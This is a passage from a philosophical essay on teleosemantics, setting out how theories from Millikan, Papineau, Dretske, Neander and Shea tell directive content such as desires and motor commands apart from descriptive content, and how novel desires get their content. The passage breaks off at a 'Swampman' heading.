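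But these verdicts depend on treating the water alone as the state. If we treat *S* and *C* together as the state, there are four equally likely combinations, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The second signal rules out two of them, which leaves 1 bit. It therefore carries 1 bit about the state, as much as it carries about the act, so it no longer looks purely directive.

| Information about | Signal equal to *S* | Signal equal to *S* XOR *C* |
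|---|---|---|
| The water (*S*) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The body (*C*) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The water and the body together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether *S* and *C* differ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether the animal stays | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the only state that matters is whether *S* and *C* differ, the first signal carries no information about the state or the act, even though the animal relies on it. If we instead count "stay if chilled and leave if overheated" as one act and the reverse as the other, the first signal carries 1 bit about the act. Zollman's game has the same problem. Once we know that Bea heard "Fight!", we also know that the attackers are in the east.

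### Instructions with parts

Chen classifies signals by whether the receiver needs further information to act. In Chen's game, the sender sees two facts, *A* and *B*, and the receiver sees a third, *C*. *A* determines whether *C* matters. If it doesn't, *B* alone determines the right act. If it does, the right act depends on both *B* and *C*, just as the animal's depends on the water and its body. Each signal has two parts. In about a third of the simulations in which the players learn to communicate perfectly, they learn to use one part for *A* and the other for *B*.

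Chen suggests that the part that corresponds to *A* is like grammatical mood, since it marks whether the receiver can act at once or has merely learned something. The part that corresponds to *B* is like the content that "The door is closed" and "Close the door" have in common. This would help Millikan, whose bee dance example couldn't explain how beliefs and desires share concepts. Chen grants, however, that someone could say the first part simply describes *A*.

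Another difficulty is that the signals Chen calls imperative are enough to determine what the receiver does, but don't represent the result the receiver is supposed to bring about. People say "Close the door" when the door is open, and the order is supposed to get it closed. In Chen's game, even in the imperative signals, the part that goes with *B* appears only when the fact it stands for already holds.

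### Pain, pleasure and value

Signals can also pass between parts of one body. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein (2016) use a signalling game to argue that pain is mostly directive. Itches are the simplest illustration. They have many causes, so an itch carries little information about what is wrong, but scratching helps with most itches. In *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, Klein and Martínez give different accounts of what pains command. Martínez thinks the command is roughly to make a certain bodily state go away, and Klein thinks it is to protect a part of the body.

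In *Pain experiences and their link to action*, Coninx (2020) examines which actions imperative theories of pain refer to and how closely pain is linked to them. Coninx concludes that no imperative content meets the theories' own criteria. The link does seem loose, since people in pain may lie still, call a doctor or carry on running.

In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina (2026) extend the imperative theory to all pleasant and unpleasant states. They argue that pleasure has a content like "Get more of this", and reject Peter Carruthers's view that it represents something as good. Their test is whether a state carries more information about behaviour or about the world. They cite a 1976 study by Mower, in which people found low temperatures pleasant when they were too hot and unpleasant when they were too cold. Pleasantness therefore carried almost no information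 about either the outside temperature or body temperature, taken separately.

This is the pond example again, and Carruthers could answer that pleasantness carries information about the two temperatures together. Martínez and Barlassina reply that the mind is unlikely to represent "cold outside and hot inside, or hot outside and cold inside", because it is a disjunction of unrelated conditions. But the conditions are related, because in both the surroundings are bringing the body back towards a healthy temperature. This is why it benefits an animal to enjoy both, and it gives Carruthers a single condition for pleasure to represent. Shea's similar reply to Artiga was stronger, because hiding from a predator and attacking it have much less in common.

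In *Directive Content*, Butlin raises the general problem that we don't know what determines whether a representation instructs its consumer to do something or describes doing it as having a certain value. He argues that the case for a liberal view of what it takes to have directive content, which might seem to be the default, is less conclusive than it first appears. He thinks there is much to be said for a stricter view. That would leave more room for reading a signal such as pleasure as a description of value.

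Mutual information between a signal and an action can't settle whether the signal is descriptive or directive. Suppose, to adapt an example from Martínez and Barlassina, that the thought of eating an apple gives someone pleasure of strength 5 and the thought of drinking water gives her pleasure of strength 1. She takes the apple, but she would have taken the water if the second figure had been 10. Neither figure determines the choice by itself, so we might say that the figures describe value and only the result of comparing them is directive. However, Klein and Martínez argue that commands come in degrees and that people give more weight to stronger ones. The figures could then be the strengths of two commands, "eat the apple" at 5 and "drink the water" at 1. She would make the same choice on either reading, and the figures would carry exactly the same information about it.

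The two readings differ over what counts as a mistake. If she eats the apple and it makes her ill, a state that represented eating it as good was false, whereas a command to eat it was satisfied. To choose between the readings, we need to know what the state was supposed to do. Learning provides some evidence. Martínez and Barlassina describe someone who expects to love a carambola, is disappointed, and is less eager the next time he sees one. If the learning mechanism was selected for making the figures it assigns to foods match how beneficial those foods are, that is a reason to regard the figures as descriptions. The reason isn't decisive, because Millikan thinks that desires are also supposed to vary with what would benefit us.

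### Do these measures replace function?

Mutual information depends only on how often things occur together, not on any history of selection. Papineau's hypothetical monkeys show why it doesn't distinguish description from direction. Suppose an eagle is present on 1 occasion in 100, and the monkeys give the eagle call on 10 of the 100, including that one. They look up whenever they hear the call and at no other time. The call then carries about 0.03 bits about whether there is an eagle and about 0.47 bits about whether they look up. By Martínez and Barlassina's test, the call would be purely directive, so it could not be false. But on Papineau's theory, a call prompted by a cloud is false.

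Information about behaviour isn't necessary for directive content either. A motor command to raise a paralysed arm carries no information about whether the arm rises, since it never does, but the command is still supposed to make the arm rise. Similarly, Martínez and Barlassina say that a marathon runner's pain commands the runner to have less of it, even though the runner ignores it and keeps going.

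They treat their test as fallible evidence of a state's content, not as a substitute for function, and they appeal to the mechanism that uses the state and to what the state is for to explain which uncertainty matters. Signalling games also have a built-in purpose, because the payoffs determine which act is right in each state of the world. In a model of evolution, the payoffs are contributions to survival and reproduction, which teleosemanticists also use to explain functions.

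With an account based on function, we can therefore say more about the animal in the pond. Whether the animal stays depends on both the first signal and its body temperature, so the signal has no effect of its own that varies by a rule as the signal varies. On Millikan's theory, this signal only describes the water. The second signal does have such an effect, so it directs. Whether it also describes the two temperatures as different depends on what the movement system was selected to do. The signal is purely directive if the system's task is only to move the animal as the signal directs, but it also describes if the task is to keep the body at a healthy temperature. The animal's history may not settle which task the system has, but the question is at least about that history and not about how we choose to divide up the states.

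## Can a theory do without consumers and still explain directives?

In the pond example, the movement system is clearly the signal's consumer. In a brain, though, one state may affect many others, some of which affect it in return, and Shea argues that this makes it very hard to pick out a single mechanism that uses the state. Dretske and Neander give consumers less weight, because they think that what a state represents depends on how it is supposed to arise. Their approach suits perception, but a desire or a motor command doesn't arise in response to the condition it represents.

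### Content from causes

Dretske's basic notion is indication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is one. A state can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain, so indication can't be mistaken. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation has the function of indicating something, a function it may fail to perform.

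Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that draw it towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead the bacteria up to their deaths. The bacteria are in error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and both descriptions seem to fit. In 1986 Dretske answered that an animal represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so there is a complete list of the signs the animal ever used.

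Neander relies on what she calls response functions, which a thing has if selection favoured it for being caused by one thing to do another. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of releasing melatonin in response to dimming light, and a visual system can have the function of going into a certain state in response to red. Neander built a theory of perception on this idea in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). As Martínez explains in a review of the same name, the theory's central claim is that a perceptual state R represents C as present if the perceptual system has the function of producing R in response to C. Neander adds a rule for chains of causes. The visual system responds to a red berry by responding to the light the berry reflects, but not the other way round, so R represents the berry's colour and not the light.

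Martínez points out that Millikan had already described response functions in 1984, using the example of a chameleon whose skin is supposed to match whatever it is sitting on. So Neander and Millikan can agree about which functions exist but disagree about which of them fix content.

### Why a command isn't a response to what it commands

Suppose R is a motor command to raise the right arm. For Neander's rule to connect R with the correct condition, the motor system must have the function of producing R in response to the arm's being up. But R normally occurs when the arm is down, and it is useful because it makes the arm go up. The motor system's history doesn't give it that function either. Neander argues that selection can only have favoured sensitivities that earlier systems had, and no earlier system produced a command because of a movement that hadn't happened yet.

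If we apply the rule anyway, we get the wrong content. Perhaps our ancestors' motor systems produced this command in response to fruit above their heads, in which case it would represent fruit overhead. Similarly, if thirst is supposed to arise in response to a shortage of water in the body, it would represent that shortage, and drinking would make the thirst false instead of satisfying it.

Some directives, such as a command to keep the arm up, occur while their conditions hold. The motor system could produce this command in response to the arm's being up, so the rule could pick out the right condition. But the rule always gives a content of the form "C is present", so it would give the command the descriptive content "the arm is up". A theory of directives therefore has to explain both how a state is connected with a particular condition and why the state is supposed to bring that condition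 about.

We could try replacing causation with correlation. Descriptions of the future already give us a reason to do so, since, as Millikan has pointed out, future events don't cause present thoughts about them. A forecast of rain can still correlate with rain, because the clouds that prompt the forecast also bring the rain. A motor command to raise an arm also correlates with the arm's going up, because it usually causes that movement. But if the command represented whatever it was supposed to correlate with, it would be a prediction, and it would be false, not just unsatisfied, when someone held the arm down. Ward objects more generally to the view that representations have the function of tracking things in the environment, because directive representations need not track anything there.

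### Perception only

Neander avoids the difficulty by limiting her theory to sensory and perceptual states. According to Martínez, she doesn't try to explain the content of thoughts, beliefs or desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of her analysis applies only to "descriptive content". A motor command is therefore not a counterexample to her theory. The encyclopedia's wording also leaves open whether the state that makes a frog snap has directive content as well as representing something small, dark and moving.

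There is nothing wrong with a theory that covers only perception. But Neander defends her account of what toads and frogs perceive partly by arguing that it fits the way cognitive scientists explain what these animals can do. Those explanations have to cover the whole process from the eye to the tongue, and neuroscientists ascribe content to motor commands as readily as to visual states. If scientific practice is a good reason to ascribe content to visual states, it is also a good reason to look for a theory that covers motor commands.

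### Dretske on desire

Dretske offered an account of desire in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a book about how reasons can explain what we do. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) introduces the problem with the example of raising an arm to turn on a computer. Neurons and muscles can surely explain the arm's movement, so it is unclear what is left for the person's desire to explain. Dretske answers by distinguishing what triggers a movement from what explains why the brain came to be organised so that this kind of state triggers that kind of movement.

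Suppose a hungry rat gets a food pellet whenever it presses a lever while a light is on. The rat already has an internal state, B, that indicates the light, but at first B has no effect on pressing. Training connects B to pressing because B indicates the light, and pressing produces food when the light is on. On Dretske's account, B thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and we can explain the rat's behaviour by what B indicates and not only by B's electrical properties.

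The pellets encourage the rat to press again only if the rat is hungry. Dretske holds that a desire is for whatever it makes rewarding in this way, so hunger is a desire for food. If the rat had been thirsty and received water for pressing, it would have learned the same movement, but its desire would have been for water. Hunger doesn't have to respond to food and can occur when there is no food anywhere. Dretske thus avoids the difficulty by explaining a desire's content in terms of a result.

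Dretske's account doesn't extend to motor commands. A command to press the lever helps to get the lever pressed, but it doesn't make pressing rewarding. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that, even if he can explain individual behaviours, he also has trouble with sequences whose parts contribute to a goal. Someone making tea fills the kettle and fetches a cup, and we understand these actions by what they are leading to, whether or not they have ever been rewarded separately.

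Later philosophers have kept the link between desire and reward. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2014) hold that to desire something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward when it comes. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) thinks that the reward system must instead expect it to be rewarding. This makes it easier to see how a desire can guide action beforehand. But someone may get exactly what they wanted and not find it rewarding, in which case the desire is satisfied although the expectation was wrong. Pober's theory therefore has to keep the desire's satisfaction condition separate from the accuracy of the expectation.

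### A separate rule for outputs

Another option is to keep Neander's rule for perception and add a second rule, that a state directs the system to produce whatever effect the state was selected for producing. The second rule is close to Papineau's account of desires. On this mixed theory, the frog's signal describes something small, dark and moving, and also directs the frog to snap at it. The motor command directs the system to raise the arm, whatever prompted the command.

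The second rule doesn't necessarily bring consumers back. A command can't raise an arm unless nerves and muscles respond to it, but that alone doesn't show that we have to mention their functions to say what the command represents. We could say that raising the arm is the command's own function.

The rule doesn't clearly pick out one effect. As with the hen's call, selection favoured the command for a series of effects: contracting muscles, raising the arm, getting the fruit and nourishing the animal. Neander can leave nutrition out of what the frog perceives because its eyes can't detect it, but she can't exclude nourishment here, because raising the arm does lead to it. Her rule about chains doesn't help either. It picks the berry over the light because responding to the light is a means of responding to the berry. Applied to effects, the same reasoning would make the command represent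 the last benefit in the series, because contracting the muscles is a means of raising the arm, and raising the arm is a means of getting food.

To limit the command's content to raising the arm, we have to say that its task is complete once the arm is up, and that getting food is the task of a larger system. Neander's malfunction test, which Papineau borrowed for desires, gives this result, because the motor system may be working perfectly when the arm goes up but there is no fruit. But we are then dividing tasks among mechanisms, much as Millikan does when she asks what a consumer's task is. The mixed theory doesn't need a consumer that interprets the command, but it still needs an account of where the command's task ends and the next mechanism's begins.

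Dretske's theory of belief also depends on use, so even his account of description isn't purely about producers. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he holds that a representation's content depends on how it is produced, but that a state is a representation only if it also has a function in guiding behaviour.

### Shea's definitions

Shea starts with what the whole system achieves, rather than assigning functions to producers or consumers. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light only just does so robustly, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. The stabilising process may be natural selection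 or learning from feedback, or the outcome may have helped the organism itself to survive.

Shea then asks how internal states help the system perform its task functions. A state usually correlates with many things, so he looks for an "unmediated" explanation, which cites the correlation that bears directly on performance. In the experiment by Mante and colleagues, one state in the monkey's prefrontal cortex correlates with both the colour of the dots on a screen and activity in the sensory cortex. The monkey gets juice for responding correctly to the dots. An explanation that cited the sensory activity would also have to include that activity's relation to the dots, and this further relation would explain the monkey's success. The state therefore represents the colour of the dots.

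This tells us which condition a state represents, but not whether the state describes the condition or directs the system to produce it. Shea's definitions of the two kinds of content are, in slightly simplified form:

1. A state directs the system to produce C if the state's producing C is part of an unmediated explanation of how the system performs its task functions.
2. A state describes C as obtaining if C's obtaining when the state occurs is part of such an explanation, by a route that doesn't go via the state's producing C.

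The last clause stops every directive from also being a description. Suppose an animal has a state that makes it seek sugar. The animal is more likely to get sugar when it is in this state, and getting sugar explains why the state is useful. Without the clause, the state would describe the animal as getting sugar as well as directing it to get some. The clause excludes this because the state is useful only by helping the animal get sugar.

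These definitions answer both parts of the difficulty. The correlation connects the command with the arm being up, even though the arm's position didn't cause the command, and the explanation of success shows that the command is supposed to produce this condition. The definition of descriptive content doesn't require the condition to cause the representation either. Shea imagines a frog whose cells respond to patches of light that attract flies. The cells fire before the flies arrive, but they could still represent where the flies are.

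Shea also addresses which effect in a series belongs in a directive's content. An animal may have one state that makes getting sugar its goal and another that moves its right hand to a certain point as the means. On his account, the first directs the animal to get sugar and the second directs it to move its hand. This is plausible, particularly if the same hand movement also serves other goals. But if a creature has only one state that always moves the hand and always gets sugar, it is less clear which effect belongs in the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about whether, for descriptions, Shea's theory inherits from Millikan's and Papineau's the problem of giving states contents that are too specific.

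### The command to raise an arm

When someone holds an arm out sideways, its weight would tip the body over if the muscles of the legs and pelvis didn't tense to prevent it. These muscles tense before sensory feedback about the arm's movement can arrive, because the balancing mechanisms react to the motor command itself. The command is therefore used both to move the arm and to keep the body balanced.

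Under the first definition, the command directs the system to raise the arm. If the person is reaching for fruit, for example, the command contributes by making the arm rise.

The second definition is harder to apply. Staying upright is also a task function, and tensing the muscles helps only if the arm is going up. If the arm stays down, tensing them pushes the body off balance in the other direction. The arm's being up therefore helps explain how the person stays upright. Shea argues that the last clause doesn't exclude this explanation, even though the command causes the arm to go up, because the balancing movements would work just as well if the command merely detected a sign that the arm was about to rise and did nothing to raise it. The command therefore also describes the arm as about to be up.

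If a friend grabs the arm and holds it down, the command is both unsatisfied and false. These are separate failures with separate effects, since the person doesn't get the fruit and may also stumble. The command's directive and descriptive contents concern the same condition, as in Millikan's example of intending to see the dentist.

In the argument about balancing, the arm case differs from the sugar case because a further behaviour, the tensing of the legs, relies on the arm's going up. Someone might object that the state that seeks sugar also passes the test, since sugar nourishes an animal whether or not the animal's own state helped to produce it. But the animal looking for sugar does nothing else that relies on its success. If it also released insulin as soon as it entered this state, to prepare for the sugar, the state would plausibly describe sugar as on its way. Shea himself says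 that the motor command gets its descriptive content from a second role in the system.

This makes the balancing mechanisms look very much like a second consumer. But Shea doesn't need to give them their own function, because staying upright is something the whole person does. We also don't need to divide the brain into producers and consumers before tracing how the command contributes to staying upright. So his account does without consumers in Millikan's sense, but it still depends on how the rest of the system uses a state.

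A corollary discharge is a motor signal that also goes to mechanisms that have to allow for the movement. It occurs even in *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. Pressure on the front of the worm sets off a steadying reflex that would get in the way when the worm pushes itself forward, so the signal that drives the worm forward also cancels the reflex. Shea suggests that the signal both directs the worm to move forward and describes the worm as moving forward under its own control. But he grants that we could instead read it as two instructions, one to move and one to switch off the reflex. His definitions seem to allow both readings at once, since the signal helps the worm by switching off the reflex, and switching it off helps only because the worm is moving.

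A command doesn't always describe its own result. On one standard model of human movement, a copy of the command goes to a forward model, a mechanism that estimates what the movement will achieve. The brain compares this estimate with the goal and corrects the movement before feedback arrives from the senses. Shea holds that this command only directs, because a separate state, the estimate, describes the result. So whether a command describes anything depends on how the brain works, which is still in dispute. In a reply to critics, Shea accepts that experiments by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues support an account of motor learning without forward models.

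### One cell as a report and as a target

The arm command has both contents at the same time. Shea's other main example is a cell that describes at one time and directs at another. The rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. Suppose the rat has worked out that the shortest way to some food is from place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. Shea supposes, to illustrate the idea, that the rat follows this route as follows:

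1. The rat is at place 1, so input from its surroundings activates cell 1. The brain also activates cell 2, as a target.
2. The brain calculates the difference between the two activities, and the rat moves so as to reduce it.
3. When the rat reaches place 2, input activates cell 2. The brain now activates cell 3 as the target, and the process repeats.

In the first step, the activity of cell 2 directs the rat to go to place 2, because the activity helps the rat reach the food by getting it there. In the third step, the activity of the same cell describes the rat as being at place 2. The activity is useful in this step because the rat is at place 2, so comparing that position with the next target sends the rat the right way. If something blocks the path after the first step, the target is unsatisfied, but nothing is false. If input activates cell 2 in the third step while the rat is somewhere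 else, the activity is false, and the rat may set off in the wrong direction.

The simple mixed theory has trouble here, because selection or learning could have favoured activity in cell 2 both for responding to place 2 and for getting the rat there. If we assign functions to the cell's activity in general, every occurrence will have both contents. We have to distinguish the occurrences by what the brain is using them for, as Shea does.

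The example also helps with the problem, which Millikan left open, of how the concept of a door can make the same contribution to a belief and to a desire. The report and the target share a cell that corresponds to one particular place. The target leads the rat to place 2 only because the rat's movements stop reducing the difference once input activates the same cell. In this case, then, the directive content depends on the descriptive content, which reverses Papineau's order of dependence.

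Dan Ryder has designed a model network that works in a similar way. It learns which things go together in the world. It can also run in reverse, with one cell set as a target while the others settle on values that would bring the target about. In Shea's example, the target is hot water and the network settles on turning the left-hand tap.

When a rat pauses, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes. The proposal assumes that the rat uses these sequences to choose its route, but Shea concedes to Krakauer that the evidence for this is not conclusive. He is also unsure whether his account extends to people's beliefs and desires, which may get their content partly from the norms we use to justify ourselves to one another.

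## How can a desire that no ancestor had get its content?

People sometimes want things that nobody has wanted before. Millikan's example is the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. Suppose that Tom is the first person ever to want this. The theories of Millikan and Papineau then seem to face a simple argument:

1. A desire's satisfaction condition is an effect that the desire has the function of producing.
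2. A thing has the function of producing an effect only if selection favoured earlier things of the same type for producing it.
3. There were no earlier desires of the same type as Tom's.
4. So Tom's desire has no satisfaction condition, which means that it has no content.

Descriptive representations raise the same problem. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, ask how people can represent traffic lights and television celebrities, which did not exist while natural selection was shaping the brain. But someone who sees a traffic light can respond to it, whereas Tom's desire can't be a response to anyone climbing Everest backward, because nobody has done it.

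Millikan rejects premise 2 because she thinks a new thing can get its function from the mechanism that made it. Other teleosemanticists keep premise 2 but count learning as selection, so a desire can acquire its own history within a few weeks. One can also reject premise 3 on the ground that Tom's desire is made up of concepts he has used before.

### From the chameleon to Mount Everest

Suppose a chameleon sits on a towel of a yellow that none of its ancestors ever encountered, and its skin turns the same yellow. Selection can't have favoured that shade, but the yellow skin still seems to have the function of hiding the chameleon. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, explains this by starting with the mechanism that arranges the pigment in the skin. Selection favoured earlier mechanisms of this type for making the skin match whatever was underneath, so the mechanism's function is to produce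 a match and not any particular colour. Since there is yellow underneath now, the mechanism is supposed to make the skin yellow. Matching skin is supposed to hide the animal, so this yellow skin is supposed to hide the chameleon on this towel. That is its derived function. (The example assumes that chameleons change colour for camouflage, though they may also do it to signal to each other.)

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that when we state a derived function, we only restate the mechanism's general function and mention the present circumstances, so Millikan is not adding a new kind of function to her theory. Roloff also specifies that a product inherits those functions that the mechanism performs by first making the product. The mechanism that produces bee dances, for example, is supposed to produce a dance, thereby send other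 bees to the nectar, and thereby bring nectar in. A particular dance therefore inherits the functions of sending bees to a particular place and of bringing nectar in.

Animals can acquire new directive states in much the same way. A baby sea otter learns what to eat from its mother. If she eats sea urchins, the baby acquires a state that makes it collect and eat sea urchins, and if she eats abalone, it learns to collect abalone instead. On Millikan's account, the learning mechanism has the function of getting the baby to eat whatever its mother eats. The state acquired from a mother who eats sea urchins therefore has the derived function of getting the baby to eat sea urchins, even if she was the first otter to try them. Millikan adds that evolved mechanisms can produce further mechanisms with their own functions. In people, some mechanisms form new concepts and others use those concepts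 to form beliefs. Tom's desire could be the product of a long chain of such mechanisms.

Tom's case is less like the otter's than it looks, however. The towel determines which colour the skin should be, and the mother's diet determines what the baby should eat, but nothing comparable determines what Tom should want. Perhaps he longed to be famous and had been reading a book of records. If his desire-forming system is supposed to produce desires whose fulfilment would benefit him, it could equally well have made him want to cross the Sahara on stilts. The system's general function doesn't determine which of these two desires he has. We can't answer that the system is supposed to get him whatever would fulfil the desire, because we are trying to explain what would fulfil it. Nor can we identify the content with the benefit, because then all his desires would have the same content.

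Derived functions explain how a new desire can have a function at all, but we need a further theory to say which function it has. Millikan writes that a bee dance is supposed to make bees fly in a direction that bears a certain relation to the dance itself. If a bee mistakenly dances at the wrong angle, it directs the others to the wrong place. By contrast, if a chameleon on a brown branch turns green by mistake, its skin isn't then supposed to hide it among leaves. Tom's desire has to resemble the dance in this respect, since something about the desire itself must connect it with climbing Everest backward.

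### Selection within a lifetime

Garson and Papineau show how learning could produce new representations without any new genes. In their simplified example, a rat enters an unfamiliar place that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. The rat tries both kinds of thing, and because only the red ones provide food, its brain keeps the connection from the "red" neuron and eliminates the one from the "blue" neuron. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because that is why it survived. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, its activity describes something edible as present. Garson and Papineau discuss only this descriptive content, but since the brain kept the connection because it made the rat feed, the activity could also direct the rat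 to eat.

They cite evidence that brains do something like this. Unexpected rewards cause a burst of dopamine, and one plausible hypothesis is that dopamine strengthens only the connections involved in getting the reward.

Millikan's definition of a direct function requires copying, but no connection copies itself in this process. Garson and Papineau think the requirement is arbitrary and that it is enough for some connections to last longer than others because of what they do. Justine Kingsbury had objected in 2008 that this is too generous, since hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones but hardness isn't their function. Garson and Papineau reply that connections in the brain compete, so one may survive by displacing another, whereas how fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others. They add that selection in the brain can build on its earlier results, as it does in evolution.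 The reply about competition is better, because they admit that some biological functions may come from a single, simple round of selection, with no earlier results to build on.

Papineau had already applied the idea to desires in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*. He imagines a woman with a recurring desire that takes her to a certain spot in a park. She isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers, the restful atmosphere or something else, and everything we would ordinarily take into account may leave the question open. On Papineau's theory, she wants whichever effect of her earlier visits led to the desire's being preserved. If that effect was the calm, she wants the calm, even if she tells her friends she goes for the flowers. If both effects contributed equally, though, the theory leaves the question open too.

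But selection within a lifetime can give content only to a desire that has already done something. The woman's desire has such a history by her tenth visit, but not on her first. Tom has never climbed anything backward, so no reward can have shaped his desire to do so. Some learning, even once complete, doesn't involve selection for effects. If a bell regularly rings before food arrives, a dog's brain links the bell with food because the two go together, whether or not the link has been useful yet. Garson and Papineau themselves explain the content of this link by a derived function. Learning therefore adds to Millikan's reply but doesn't replace it.

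### Building new desires out of old concepts

Tom's desire is new as a whole, but he already has concepts of Everest, of climbing and of going backward. If each concept contributes in a regular way to the thoughts that contain it, these contributions could determine what would satisfy the desire. This would explain the connection between the desire and its satisfaction condition, which derived functions do not explain.

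Some concepts are also new. Roloff reports Garson's objection that derived functions allow only limited novelty. Bees can represent new places by varying the angle and length of a dance, but they couldn't represent communism this way. Roloff answers that human concept formation is much more flexible. When someone first hears about democracy, an evolved mechanism is supposed to form a concept of whatever that person has just encountered, so the new concept has the derived function of collecting information about democracy. This is a fair reply to Garson, but "whatever that person has just encountered" covers too much. A child who first hears about democracy in a lesson has also encountered a teacher's opinion, a system of voting and a long word. We need to know why the concept is of democracy rather than one of these.

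Garson and Papineau describe a partial answer from Millikan's 2017 book, *Beyond Concepts*. Suppose someone has a single concept that both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation activate. He eats some cotton candy and concludes that the stuff is sweet, then later tries some fibreglass and concludes that it isn't. The contradiction leads him to drop the concept or split it in two. Concepts that keep producing consistent judgements survive, and they tend to be the ones that track a single real thing. This is also a form of selection, but it favours consistency rather than food or any other reward. It could help explain the case of the child and democracy, since someone who confused democracy with the teacher's opinion would soon run into contradictions.

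On this proposal, a new desire depends on beliefs for its content. Someone who wants cotton candy for the first time has a concept of it that was retained because it produced consistent beliefs. Papineau's theory reverses this order and uses the functions of desires to interpret beliefs. He can avoid a circle if the explanation proceeds in layers. Desires with their own histories, such as the desire for food, fix the content of some beliefs. Those beliefs fix the content of the concepts in them, and people can then combine these concepts into desires that have no history. His account of desire, on which a desire's content is the effect it was selected for, then applies directly only to desires with their own histories.

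What a desire is for also depends on how the mind combines its concepts. Wanting the dog to chase the cat and wanting the cat to chase the dog involve the same concepts, combined differently. A teleosemanticist would say that the combining mechanism has a function too. Perhaps earlier combinations of "climb" with "the oak" and of "walk" with "backward" were useful because they led people to climb the oak and to walk backward. The same way of combining concepts would then give Tom's desire its satisfaction condition. Both Papineau and Millikan rely on something of this sort, but neither has worked it out in detail.

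### Desires that lower fitness

Some people want to stay celibate all their lives. Natural selection is unlikely to have favoured a desire because it left people childless, so this desire seems to lack a suitable history of selection and to work against what selection favours.

Papineau can answer that selection favoured our ways of acquiring desires because the desires they produced were generally useful, even if not every one was. On Millikan's account, if celibacy does someone no good, the system that produced the desire for it has partly failed at its task. But Millikan also holds that a badly made product can have a derived function it is unable to perform. A harmful desire can therefore have a function, just as a false belief or a malformed heart can.

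This answer works only if desires are like bee dances rather than the chameleon's skin. When a chameleon turns green on a brown branch, its skin is still supposed to match the branch. If desires worked that way, the function of a misguided desire for celibacy would be to bring about whatever the system should have made the person want, which might be children. We have to appeal to the concepts the desire contains to explain why it is still a desire for celibacy.

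Addiction is a harder case, because the harmful desire may not depend on concepts. Cocaine releases dopamine directly, without benefiting the person, and so strengthens the connections that led to taking it. Garson and Papineau find it natural to say that the resulting behaviour has the function of getting cocaine. They argue that this can't be a derived function, since the learning mechanism evolved to produce behaviour that had led to real benefits. They conclude that learning can create functions independently of evolution. Roloff replies that the mechanism strengthens connections in its usual way and only the source of the dopamine is abnormal. On Millikan's definition, a product inherits functions as long as its producer worked in approximately the normal way.

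Roloff is probably right that the strengthened connections have a derived function, but the function they inherit may be to get something beneficial, such as food, rather than cocaine, in which case they fail to perform it. Garson and Papineau have a similar difficulty. On their account, the connections persisted because they led to dopamine release, so the user's desire might be for dopamine release and not for cocaine.

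The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures with a desire that is useful for reasons unrelated to what it seems to be for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these creatures, the kimu, who can't see colours until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable internal state in response to red. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise or red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valleys at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because the climbers avoid them. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see something red, but according to the encyclopedia, Millikan's theory implies that they don't. A derived function could give them this desire if they already had a general mechanism for forming concepts and desires. If they merely inherited a state that sends them uphill, then on Millikan's theory they don't want to see red. Pietroski's intuition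 is strongest if we imagine a kimu that looks for red things in many different ways, but such a flexible kimu would probably have the general mechanism.

### Impossible, idle and momentary desires

Millikan's appeal to the system that produces desires explains how the desire to square the circle with ruler and compasses alone can have a function although nobody can fulfil it. It doesn't explain how this desire differs from others that nobody can fulfil, such as the desire to divide every angle into three equal parts by the same means. Millikan's mapping rule pairs representations with possible states of affairs, so it has none to pair with either desire. Yet a mathematician could want to do one of these things without wanting to do the other.

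Papineau faces a parallel problem about beliefs that are always true. On his theory, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which it fulfils its purpose. Snow is always white and grass is always green, so the belief that snow is white fulfils its purpose if and only if grass is green. But that isn't what the belief represents. He answers that we must work out a belief's truth condition from the contributions of its parts, and the concept of snow contributes something different from the concept of grass. He adds that most of this also applies to desires. The mathematician's two desires differ because one contains the concept of a circle and the other the concept of an angle. No possible result distinguishes impossible desires, so they depend on composition even more than Tom's desire does.

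Composition can explain how a farmer's desire that it rain tomorrow comes to be about rain, since she has a concept of rain from her beliefs about the weather. But she could use the same concepts to predict rain, so composition doesn't explain what makes her state a desire. It is a desire because it belongs to a system whose function is to fulfil desires when circumstances allow. For instance, if she learned that a pilot could make it rain by seeding the clouds, her desire might lead her to phone the pilot, while a prediction of rain would not.

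A desire may also occur only once and never be acted on. Someone on a train might briefly want to wave to a stranger on the platform, decide against it and never have the desire again. Learning can't have selected this desire, because it had no effects. Roloff points out that an item can have a derived function without being selected itself, as long as the mechanism that produced it was selected. But because the desire led to no behaviour, we can work out what it was for only from its parts. If a state without any familiar parts occurred once and did nothing, the theory would give us no way to say what it was a desire for. That seems acceptable, since we would have little reason to call such a state a desire.

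### Swampman

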